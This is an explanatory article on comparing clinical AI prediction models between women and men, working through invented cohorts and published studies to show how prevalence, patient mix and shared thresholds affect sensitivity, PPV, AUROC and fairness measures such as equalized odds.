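# Comparing clinical AI prediction models between women and men when the outcome is more common in one sex

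## What is compared when a model is checked by sex

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will later have an outcome such as death within 30 days. Some models are short formulas and others are large neural networks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: a regression formula for the risk of a permanent stoma after colon cancer surgery, and a deep-learning model that uses heart tracings taken during a normal rhythm to look for patients whose rhythm is irregular at other times. The outcome a model predicts is its event, and a patient who has the event is a case. Checking a model by sex means measuring its performance separately in women and men and comparing the results.

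*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals most often used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. A hospital may know that its model looks accurate overall but not whether it works equally well for women and men.

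Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, though only 57% had evaluated all or most of their models for bias. "Bias" is a broad term, so a hospital could have answered yes to the survey without comparing women and men.

Published results by sex are scarcer. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) identifies 505 AI devices with a clinical performance study in the public files of the US Food and Drug Administration. The files had any information on sex subgroups for only 145 of these devices (28.7%), and the number with a performance figure for each sex may be smaller still. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) reviews 60 papers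 on machine-learning models in heart failure, three of which drew attention to sex differences in performance. The search dates from 2022, so the share may have risen since.

### From patient data to a flag

A model takes in data about a patient (age, blood results, past diagnoses, perhaps an X-ray) and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the chance of the event. To act on the scores, the hospital picks a decision threshold, and the software flags patients for action, such as a further test or a referral, if their score is at or above it.

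The ADNEX model, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women who are about to have surgery for it. This helps the surgeon choose between advanced and conservative surgery. According to Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, so there is no single correct value.

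Van Calster and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model flagged 578 women, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour. A higher threshold would spare some of the 164 women a needless operation, but the model would miss more cancers.

A threshold sorts patients into four groups. True positives are flagged and have the event, while false positives are flagged but do not have it. Missed cases, or false negatives, have the event but are not flagged, and true negatives are not flagged and do not have the event.

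### An invented cohort

ADNEX is used only in women, so its performance cannot be compared between the sexes. That comparison needs a separate table for each sex. Suppose a hospital runs one model, with the same threshold for everyone, on 2,000 men and 1,000 women. The event occurs in 200 of the men (10%) and 40 of the women (4%).

| Men | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 180 false positives | 340 |
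| Not flagged | 40 missed cases | 1,620 true negatives | 1,660 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

| Women | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 true positives | 96 false positives | 128 |
| Not flagged | 8 missed cases | 864 true negatives | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the usual performance measures are fractions of these counts. They differ mainly in the denominator, which is the number of patients in the group being measured, and much confusion about sex differences comes from losing track of which group that is.

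| Measure | Definition | Denominator | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of patients who have the event | All patients | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of patients with the event whom the model flags | Patients with the event | 200 | 40 |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag | Patients without the event | 1,800 | 960 |
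| False positive rate | Share of patients without the event whom the model flags (one minus specificity) | Patients without the event | 1,800 | 960 |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | Share of flagged patients who have the event | Flagged patients | 340 | 128 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity | Patients with the event plus flagged patients, with true positives counted twice | 540 | 168 |
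| AUROC | Chance that a random patient with the event scores higher than a random patient without it | Pairs of one patient with the event and one without | 360,000 | 38,400 |

Sensitivity is 160/200 = 80% in men and 32/40 = 80% in women. Specificity is 1,620/1,800 = 90% in men and 864/960 = 90% in women. Calculating the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires every patient's score, and the tables do not contain these. In this cohort the AUROC is 0.93 in both sexes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By all three measures, the model does equally well for women and men.

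PPV is how likely a flagged patient is to have the event, which is what a doctor wants to know on seeing a flag. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by their true outcome, which nobody knows when the flag appears. PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the model, so equal sensitivity and specificity in women and men do not guarantee equal PPV.

F1 has the same dependence because it is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a model needs both a fairly high PPV and a fairly high sensitivity to reach a high F1. True negatives are not part of the calculation, so F1 would stay the same even if the 1,620 men and 864 women whom the model correctly did not flag doubled in number.

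AUROC does not use a threshold. When a hospital calculates it separately by sex, it compares men who have the event only with men who do not, and women who have the event only with women who do not. An AUROC of 0.93 in women therefore does not indicate whether women's scores are higher or lower than men's.

The counts alone are not enough to calculate two other properties. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the event. Net benefit weighs true positives against false positives, based on how much harm an unnecessary action does.

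Overall sensitivity is a poor guide to how the model performs in women, because men account for 200 of the cohort's 240 cases. If the model had caught only 16 of the 40 cases in women, sensitivity in women would have halved to 40%, but overall sensitivity would have fallen only from 80% to 73%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is even less useful when the event is rare. A model that flagged nobody would classify 2,760 of these 3,000 patients correctly while missing every case.

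The gap between the sexes on a measure is the value in men minus the value in women, so a positive gap means a higher value in men. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* reports these gaps for three general-purpose AI models used to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AUROC was 0.774 in male and 0.744 in female patients, a gap of +0.030. The specificity gap was larger, at +0.088, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) from +0.015 to +0.162. Sensitivity hardly differed between the sexes. A model can therefore have a gap on one measure and almost none on another, so anyone claiming that it "works equally well" in both sexes needs to say on which measure.

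In imaging studies, the denominator may be images rather than patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested chest X-ray models on 52,703 images from 18,289 female patients and 67,350 images from 19,552 male patients, or roughly three images per patient. Images of one person resemble each other, and counting images gives more weight to people who have many X-rays, often because they are sicker. The researchers therefore kept all of a patient's images together in their statistical tests.

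### Recorded sex, and whom it leaves out

Lotfinia and colleagues use "gender" in their title, but their data contain sex, recorded as male or female. This mistake is common. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, describe sex as having several components: sex assigned at birth, sex on legal documents, and biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender is social and covers a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither, how they present themselves, and the norms and institutions that treat women and men differently.

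Deb and colleagues examined MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that millions of clinicians use. They found 84 tools that ask for sex or gender, all with exactly two options. In 16 of them (19%), the label and the options do not match. For instance, a screening score for sleep apnoea asks for gender but offers "male" and "female". Of 70 studies behind the tools that explicitly mentioned sex or gender, 55 took the entry from health records and 13 relied on self-report.

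Nearly all studies compare patients by recorded sex, the male or female entry in the patient's record. For most people, it is a good stand-in for sex assigned at birth. *Epidemiologic Questionnaire (EPI-Q)* compares the record with patients' own answers about their sex at birth and reports a kappa of 0.986, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An audit by recorded sex is a sound comparison of two large groups, and errors in the entry will rarely explain a sizeable gap between them.

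The sex entry in a patient's record works less well for intersex people, whose chromosomes, hormones or anatomy do not fit the usual pattern of either sex. Switzerland allows only male or female at birth registration. In a group of 561 Swiss patients with such differences, *Prevalence of Differences of Sex Development Among Pediatric Endocrine Care Centers* reports a mismatch between chromosomes and registered sex in 28 of 177 patients with 46,XY chromosomes (the usual male set) and 12 of 118 with 46,XX (the usual female set). A model that uses "female" to stand for a particular biology will be wrong about some of these patients, and an audit that uses the same entry cannot detect those errors.

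For transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, the entry may reflect either one, depending on the hospital and on whether anyone has changed it. *Validating a Case Definition for Transgender Adults Using Administrative Data* puts the transgender share of adults in the Canadian province of Alberta at 1.04%, based on health data, compared with 0.33% for Canada in the 2021 census. A cohort of 3,000 would therefore include between 10 and 31 transgender people, with perhaps three cases among them at most if the event were as common as it is in the men. That is too few for any hospital to estimate sensitivity, so several would have to pool their data, and their records would have to identify transgender patients.

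Health record systems often do not record sex assigned at birth separately from gender identity. Streed, Navarra and colleagues (2024), in *Sex, sexual orientation, and gender identity data collection*, surveyed staff at 41 US health centres in 2022. The record system collected gender identity at 25 of the centres, had a separate question for sex assigned at birth at 22, and collected intersex status at three. The survey recruited through professional networks, which probably favoured centres with an interest in the subject, so these data may have been collected less often nationally.

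Federal requirements have since become narrower. The US standard for exchanging health data, *USCDI Version 3.1* (2025), requires support for the values Female and Male and no longer includes gender identity. Certification guidance for health software, *Clinical quality measures (CQMs) filter*, also drops the requirement to support a "sex parameter for clinical use", a field that can show staff which sex-specific range applies to a test. Vendors may keep these fields, but certification no longer requires them. Deb and colleagues suggest that future models might use more specific facts, such as hormone exposure or anatomy, if hospitals collect them routinely and they improve prediction.

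### Why the event is often commoner in one sex

In the invented cohort, the event is two and a half times as common in men. Differences that large are common in real diseases. Abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst, is several times as common in men as in women, while fractures from weakened bones are more common in women. *Introducing FREMML* describes a model that identifies people at high risk of such a fracture in the near future. Its published sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply that about 1.2% of the women and 0.6% of the men had one. Biology, such as bone loss after menopause, explains part of these differences. Smoking, occupation and age also contribute, age because women live longer and many diseases are more common in old age.

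The relevant prevalence in an audit is how often the event the model predicts occurs among the patients it assesses, which can differ greatly from the pattern in the general population. The models in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* predict outcomes in people who already have an aneurysm, so men's higher risk of developing one does not determine how often the predicted outcome occurs in each sex. A dataset can also include fewer women than men without the event being rarer among the women. In one of the heart failure datasets that Straw and colleagues used, 62 of the 194 men and 34 of the 105 women died, which is 32% in both groups.

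Recorded prevalence also depends on who finds the event and how. Straw and colleagues cite evidence that the standard criteria for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood, miss one in five heart attacks in women. If a hospital relies on those criteria, its data will record some women who had a heart attack as not having had one. Recorded prevalence in women is then too low, and when a model correctly flags one of these women, the result is counted as a false positive. In the invented cohort, the 200 men and 40 women recorded as having the event are exactly the patients who had it.

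## AUROC: how well the model ranks patients within each sex

In the invented cohort, the event is two and a half times as common in men as in women, yet the AUROC is 0.93 in both sexes. This is possible because AUROC is based on pairs of patients, one with the event (a case) and one without (a non-case). It is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the case the higher score, with ties counting as half.

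### A calculation with six patients

Suppose a model has scored six women. Two are cases, with scores of 0.80 and 0.35, and four are non-cases, with scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each case with each non-case gives eight pairs.

| | Non-case, 0.50 | Non-case, 0.30 | Non-case, 0.20 | Non-case, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case, 0.80 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Case, 0.35 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

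Seven of the eight pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the model flags one of the two cases, a sensitivity of 50%, and no non-cases. At 0.50 it also flags one of the four non-cases, a false positive rate of 25%. At 0.35 it flags the other case too, and sensitivity reaches 100%. The curve has a height of 0.5 over the first quarter of the graph and 1 over the rest. The area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, the same as the share of correct pairs.

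AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC at 0.91. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

### Why prevalence drops out

If we duplicated each of the two cases, there would be four cases and 16 pairs, 14 of them correct, and the AUROC would still be 0.875. Real new cases would not have exactly the same scores, so the estimate would change a little, but it would be as likely to rise as to fall if the new cases were the same kind of patient as the old ones.

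In symbols, AUROC = P(R₁ > R₀), where R₁ is the score of a random case and R₀ is the score of a random non-case. The formula does not include prevalence. If 40 men in the invented cohort had the event instead of 200, the number of male pairs would fall from 360,000 to 78,400. The expected AUROC would still be 0.93, but the estimate would be less precise.

Some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare events because a model can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. They often recommend AUPRC, the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this criticism because AUROC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases and is meant to measure only that. AUPRC changes with prevalence, so it is a poor way to compare that ability between a sex with many cases and a sex with few.

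### A gap can come from the mix of patients

AUROC is unaffected by prevalence only if the cases are alike in both groups and the non-cases are too, which is seldom true of women and men. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that groups with very different prevalence may also differ in their mix of patients.

For example, suppose a model uses only age, and gives everyone over 70 a risk of 20% and everyone else a risk of 2%. Suppose both figures are exactly right for women and for men.

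| | Over 70 | 70 or under | Cases over 70 | Cases 70 or under | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 500 | 500 | 100 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 women | 900 | 100 | 180 | 2 | 0.55 |

The AUROC gap of +0.18 comes from the ages of the patients being compared, not from a fault in the model. Most of the women's pairs consist of two women over 70, whose scores are tied. Many more of the men's pairs are easy to rank because the case is old and the non-case is younger.

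Real models behave the same way. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis by Pennells and colleagues of a coronary heart disease model tested in several studies. The C statistic, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, rose by about 0.05 with each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. A gap of that size between women and men could therefore come from a wider spread of ages in one sex.

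*Construction and Validation of a Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model for Non-Smokers* gives an example from China. The AUROC for cancer within five years was 0.755 in all participants, but 0.664 in those under 60 and 0.661 in those aged 60 or over. Splitting the group by age removed pairs that were easy to rank because one person was much older than the other. The same model had an AUROC of 0.816 in men and 0.694 in women, a gap of +0.122. The women may have been more alike in age, the predictors may work less well in women, or both. The AUROCs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they were calculated on the data used to build the model.

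AUROC also depends on how severe the disease is and how patients came to be diagnosed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the "spectrum effect" as variation in a test's performance between patient groups and between settings. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that, across 17 hospitals, the C statistics of several ovarian cancer models ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in specialist cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of MRI for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher (presumably on an odds scale) in studies of patients with symptoms. If doctors find mainly advanced disease in one sex and early disease in the other, the model will probably have a higher AUROC in the sex with advanced disease.

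Equal AUROCs can also mislead. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examines a statistical test that compares C statistics to judge whether two populations differ. The test indicated a difference when only the patient mix differed, even though the predictors worked equally well. It indicated no difference when the predictors were weaker in the new population but its patients were more varied, because the two effects offset each other. Similarly, a model could be worse for women and still have the same AUROC in both sexes if the women were more varied than the men.

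One way to separate the two causes is to calculate a model-based C statistic, the value expected from the spread of predicted risks in a group if those risks are correct. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* uses it to measure the influence of patient mix. In the age example, it would be 0.73 for men and 0.55 for women, the same as the observed values, so patient mix would account for the entire gap. Another option is weighting, which *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends for differences of this kind. An analyst could give younger women more weight so that the women's age distribution matched the men's, and then recalculate the AUROC.

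### Ranking women against men

AUROC is calculated separately for each sex, so lowering every woman's score by the same amount would leave both AUROCs unchanged. But if a hospital ranks all its patients in one list, the women would move down it.

If scores in the invented cohort follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 among cases and among non-cases, an AUROC of 0.93 means that the average case scores 2.09 standard deviations above the average non-case. This is because AUROC = Φ(2.09/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering all the women's scores by half a standard deviation puts the average female case only 1.59 standard deviations above the average male non-case, so the AUROC for that comparison is Φ(1.59/√2) = 0.87. The average male case is then 2.59 standard deviations above the average female non-case, and the AUROC is Φ(2.59/√2) = 0.97.

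| Case | Non-case | Pairs | Correct, no shift | Correct, women's scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 360,000 | 93% | 93% |
| Woman | Woman | 38,400 | 93% | 93% |
| Man | Woman | 192,000 | 93% | 97% |
| Woman | Man | 72,000 | 93% | 87% |
| All cases | All non-cases | 662,400 | 93% | 93% |

The AUROC for the whole cohort does not show the shift either. Only 11% of all pairs consist of a female case and a male non-case, and the gain in the more numerous pairs of a male case and a female non-case offsets the loss in these pairs.

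In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) proposed measuring the two mixed rows directly. Their cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, is the chance that a random case from one group outranks a random non-case from the other. They applied it to a model that predicts coronary heart disease within ten years, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham study. The AUROC was 0.768 in both sexes. Male cases outranked female non-cases 79.5% of the time, but female cases outranked male non-cases only 73.7% of the time. The standard errors were 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

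It is harder to say whether such a difference is a fault. Kallus and Zhou caution that calling it a problem when prevalence differs involves the value judgement that a random case in either group should face the same risk of being ranked too low. In the invented cohort, the odds of the event are 1 to 9 in men and 1 to 24 in women, so correct predicted risks would be lower in women. If the scores, expressed as log odds, follow bell curves of equal width, correct risks would put women 0.47 standard deviations below men with the same outcome, which is almost exactly the shift in the table. A cross-group difference therefore shows who would wait longer in a queue ordered by risk, but an auditor needs to check calibration before calling the scores wrong.

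### Cross-group results for the PREVENT equations

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extended the idea to studies that follow patients over time. Their measure is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event sooner has the higher score. They used the health records of about 20,000 American patients to apply it to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular disease risk, which are separate for women and men.

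| Outcome | Two men | Two women | Man has event first, woman later | Woman has event first, man later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Disease from clogged arteries | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

PREVENT ranked patients more accurately among women than among men, with a gap of −0.080 for all cardiovascular disease. In pairs of one woman and one man, it was more often right when the man had the event first, by 0.060. Women at high risk were therefore more likely than men at high risk to be ranked too low in a shared list, but an auditor who looked only at the first two columns would conclude that women had the advantage. Wang and colleagues do not consider the cross-sex difference substantial, and they give no confidence intervals for it.

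A second analysis in the same paper shows that within-sex figures can barely change even when a model's ranking of men against women changes a lot. Models predicted deaths among 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over, with and without sex as an input. Removing sex changed the within-sex figures from 0.598 to 0.601 in men and from 0.668 to 0.669 in women. In pairs of one man and one woman, the model that included sex ranked the two correctly 80% of the time when the man died first, but 43% of the time when the woman did, which is worse than chance. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%.

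With more than two groups, the number of cross-group figures grows quickly. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) reduces this number by comparing each group's cases with the non-cases of all other groups together, and each group's non-cases with the others' cases. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, reduce it further by giving each group a single number, the share of correctly ranked pairs among all pairs with at least one member of the group.

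The researchers tested PREVENT's predictions of disease from clogged arteries on 166,088 patients, 2,934 of whom had the event. They discuss results by race, ethnicity and insurance, not sex. The ordinary AUROC was 0.781 in Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.777 in other patients, while the new measure was 0.710 and 0.785. When the researchers used the time to the event instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the new measure was 0.841 and 0.775, which reversed the order of the groups. The new measure is hard to rely on if the group with the higher value depends on how the analyst defines the outcome.

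The single number also works poorly for comparing two sexes, because it combines both kinds of mixed pair, and a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. In the invented cohort with women's scores shifted down, it would be 0.94 for women and 0.93 for men, and these similar values would not show the shift. With only two groups, an auditor can easily report all four figures.

### Sybil: a gap in one group of patients but not another

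Sybil is a deep-learning model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose CT scan. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested its one-year score on 5,911 scans from 3,492 people in an American screening trial of heavy smokers. The AUROC was 0.88 in women (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90) and 0.81 in men (0.78 to 0.84). The difference (men minus women) was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to −0.03, calculated from the two separate intervals. The true interval may be a little wider because many people contributed more than one scan.

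Prevalence cannot explain the gap in AUROC, because about 10% of the scans in each sex showed cancer. Sybil was not short of male examples either, as most of its training data came from men. To see whether patient mix explained the gap, Gaur and colleagues took the ten characteristics that differed most between the sexes, such as smoking habits and work history, and compared women and men with and without each one. Among people who had done work hazardous to the lungs without a mask, the AUROC was 0.79 in both sexes. Among everyone else, it was 0.89 in women and 0.82 in men, so this work history does not explain the overall gap.

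Height was the exception, because among people of similar height the gap shrank to about −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, compared with 76% of the men, so the comparison among tall people includes few women. The researchers do not accept height as a medical explanation, because it has no strong link to lung cancer. They suggest that Sybil may have learned a shortcut, since its developers had shown that it could infer a person's sex and height from the scan.

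Results from two other models on the same scans make patient mix a less likely explanation. A deep-learning model that uses only the nodules (small spots in the lung) had an AUROC of 0.89 in both sexes. PanCan2b, a conventional risk formula, had an AUROC of 0.79 in men and 0.78 in women. If the men's cancers were harder to tell from harmless nodules, these models should have done worse in men too. The men's scans could still contain something outside the nodules that makes Sybil, which analyses the whole scan, less accurate.

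The one-year gap did not appear in ordinary screening. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* covers 10,573 scans from 6,127 people screened in one health system between 2015 and 2021. For cancer within one year, Sybil's AUROC was 0.89 in both women (interval 0.85 to 0.93) and men (0.85 to 0.94). For cancer within six years, it was 0.87 in women (0.83 to 0.93) and 0.79 in men (0.72 to 0.86).

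Studies may disagree about the one-year score partly because they selected scans differently. Gaur and colleagues used only scans with nodules, which excluded people with clear lungs, the easiest non-cases to identify. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot assume that an AUROC gap between women and men found elsewhere, or the absence of one, will hold for its own patients.

### Language models reading chest X-rays

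*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* removes some differences in patient mix by design. For each of three findings, the researchers chose 375 X-rays with the finding and 375 without it from each sex. They used one X-ray per patient and roughly matched the ages of women and men. Fixing prevalence at 50% does not distort the AUROC, but PPV in such a sample does not show what PPV would be in a clinic.

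In March and April 2026, they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each finding was present and how confident the model was, from 0 to 100. They did not tell the models the patient's sex. An answer of "present" with a confidence of 80 became a score of 0.80, and "absent" with the same confidence became 0.20. The models used only a few confidence levels, so many scores were tied and the AUROCs are fairly coarse.

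| Gap in AUROC (95% confidence interval) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | +0.013 (−0.024 to +0.051) | +0.027 (−0.019 to +0.077) | +0.030 (−0.015 to +0.077) |
| Fluid in the lungs | +0.031 (−0.006 to +0.067) | +0.045 (−0.003 to +0.089) | +0.007 (−0.040 to +0.051) |
| Fluid around the lungs | −0.011 (−0.045 to +0.022) | −0.002 (−0.053 to +0.050) | −0.022 (−0.068 to +0.023) |

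All nine intervals include zero, so none of the gaps is clearly different from zero. Eight of the nine also include a gap of 0.05 in one direction or the other, so the study does not establish equal performance either. All six gaps for an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs favour men. This is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three models were tested on the same X-rays, and a batch of unusually clear images from men would have raised the gaps for all three.

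For fluid in the lungs, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.852 in men and 0.821 in women, the highest of the three models in both sexes. It answered "present" for only 5.3% of the men and 3.2% of the women who had the finding. It ranked the X-rays well, but its cut-off was so high that it missed nearly every case.

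## Sensitivity and false positive rate at a shared threshold

A hospital normally applies one threshold to all its patients. If every woman's score dropped by the same amount, the AUROC within each sex would not change, but fewer women would reach the threshold. A group's operating point is its sensitivity and false positive rate at a given threshold, and women and men can have different operating points at the same threshold.

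### How a shift in scores changes both rates

Suppose again that scores in the invented cohort follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 among cases and among non-cases. A sensitivity of 80% means that the average case scores 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. A false positive rate of 10% means that the average non-case scores 1.28 below it. The distance between the two averages is 2.12, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.12/√2) = 0.933. (The distance of 2.09 used earlier comes from the rounded value of 0.93.)

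If every woman's score falls by half a standard deviation, the average female case is 0.34 standard deviations above the threshold and the average female non-case is 1.78 below it. Sensitivity in women becomes Φ(0.34) = 63%, and the false positive rate becomes 1 − Φ(1.78) = 4%. The averages are still 2.12 standard deviations apart, so the AUROC does not change.

| Shift in women's scores (standard deviations) | Sensitivity in women | False positive rate in women | Missed cases among 40 | False positives among 960 | AUROC in women |
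|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 91% | 22% | 4 | 209 | 0.93 |
| None | 80% | 10% | 8 | 96 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 63% | 4% | 15 | 36 | 0.93 |
| −1.0 | 44% | 1% | 23 | 11 | 0.93 |

With the shift of −0.5, the model misses seven more women who have the event and wrongly flags 60 fewer who do not. Sensitivity is 17 percentage points lower in women than in men, which looks like a disadvantage for women, and the false positive rate is 6 points lower, which looks like an advantage. Both differences come from the same shift, so an auditor who reports only one describes its effect incompletely.

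The two rates together can also suggest whether the model ranks one sex less well. If women have lower sensitivity and a higher false positive rate than men, a shift cannot fully explain the difference, because it moves both rates in the same direction. The women's ROC curve must then lie below the men's at the women's false positive rate. If both rates are lower in women, the curves may be the same or different. As a rough check, Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) in each sex gives the distance between the average case and the average non-case, if the bell curves are a fair description. In the shifted cohort, it is 2.12 in both sexes.

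A simple shift in scores does not explain the difference between the sexes for Sybil, the lung cancer model with a higher one-year AUROC in women. In one large subgroup, Gaur and colleagues found a sensitivity of 56% in men and 65% in women at the threshold that gave 90% specificity overall. At a much lower threshold, which gave 90% sensitivity overall, specificity was 46% in men and 56% in women. If women's scores were merely higher, women would have had more false positives at every threshold, but at the lower one they had fewer.

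A shift does not have to change both rates by the same amount. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly reported fluid in the lungs on 50.1% of the men's X-rays and 57.6% of the women's, a gap of −7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −14.7 to −0.4). Sensitivity differed little between the sexes. A single shift could explain both results because the model's sensitivity was already about 88%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a shift large enough to explain the false positives would raise sensitivity by only three or four points, too little to detect with 375 positive X-rays per sex.

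### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two definitions of fairness that use these rates. A model satisfies equalized odds if its flags are independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no flag and two sexes, this means two equalities:

- P(flag | case, woman) = P(flag | case, man)
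- P(flag | non-case, woman) = P(flag | non-case, man)

Equalized odds requires sensitivity and the false positive rate to each be the same in women and men. Equal opportunity requires only one of these equalities, the one for people with the outcome that the definition treats as advantaged. In lending, for example, people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan. In medicine, the usual counterpart is equal sensitivity, because a flag gives a patient with the disease access to treatment. Where a flag leads to something harmful, such as major surgery, equal opportunity can be met despite a large difference between women and men in needless operations.

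The model satisfies both definitions in the original cohort but neither in the shifted one. Hardt and colleagues contrast these definitions with demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. A perfect model would satisfy equalized odds in the invented cohort, but it would fail demographic parity because it would flag 10% of the men and 4% of the women.

Women and men can have equal AUROCs, and even ROC curves of exactly the same shape, without having equalized odds at a shared threshold. Hardt and colleagues call two curves "identical" if each threshold gives the same point on both, and "matching" if the curves contain the same points but reach them at different thresholds. The shifted cohort has matching curves, so women can have the same 80% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate as men, but only at a threshold half a standard deviation lower. If the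 curves differ in shape, separate thresholds can equalize both rates only where the curves cross. Equalizing them elsewhere requires flagging some patients at random, and the result can be no better than the model's performance in the group it ranks less well.

It is debatable whether a clinical model should satisfy equalized odds when the event is rarer in women. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score will usually violate equalized odds if its predicted risks are correct in each group. For example, in the invented cohort, correct risks would put women's scores about 0.47 standard deviations below those of men with the same outcome, as calculated earlier. At a threshold that gives men 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, women would then have roughly 65% and 4%. The model would miss roughly 35% of the women's cases and 20% of the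 men's, even though every predicted risk was correct.

Outcomes, sex and scores alone also cannot show why a shift exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations with the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score. In one, the score combines a measurement that is equally informative in both groups with an adjustment for group membership. In the other, the score uses only a characteristic that differs between the groups and directly affects the outcome, such as wealth in lending. Many people would object to the adjustment more than to the use of wealth, so an auditor needs to know something about the inputs and the disease to judge whether a difference in operating points is unfair.

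### A test of 117 chest X-ray models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether medical imaging models differ between patient groups mainly in how well they rank patients or in the errors they make at the threshold. Earlier studies of individual chest X-ray models had found similar AUROCs but different error rates between racial groups. The researchers wanted to know whether the same was true across many models and within one hospital.

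The researchers used nine publicly available image encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers. Three had been developed for medical images and six for images in general. Without changing the encoders, the researchers fitted 117 logistic regression models to these numbers, one for each combination of encoder and finding. There were 13 findings, such as pneumonia, a fracture or an enlarged heart.

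The researchers set a single threshold for each model so that the model flagged 80% of the X-rays with the finding in a separate validation set. They used that threshold for all patients and hospitals. Sensitivity was 80% for the validation patients as a whole, so it could be higher in one sex and lower in the other.

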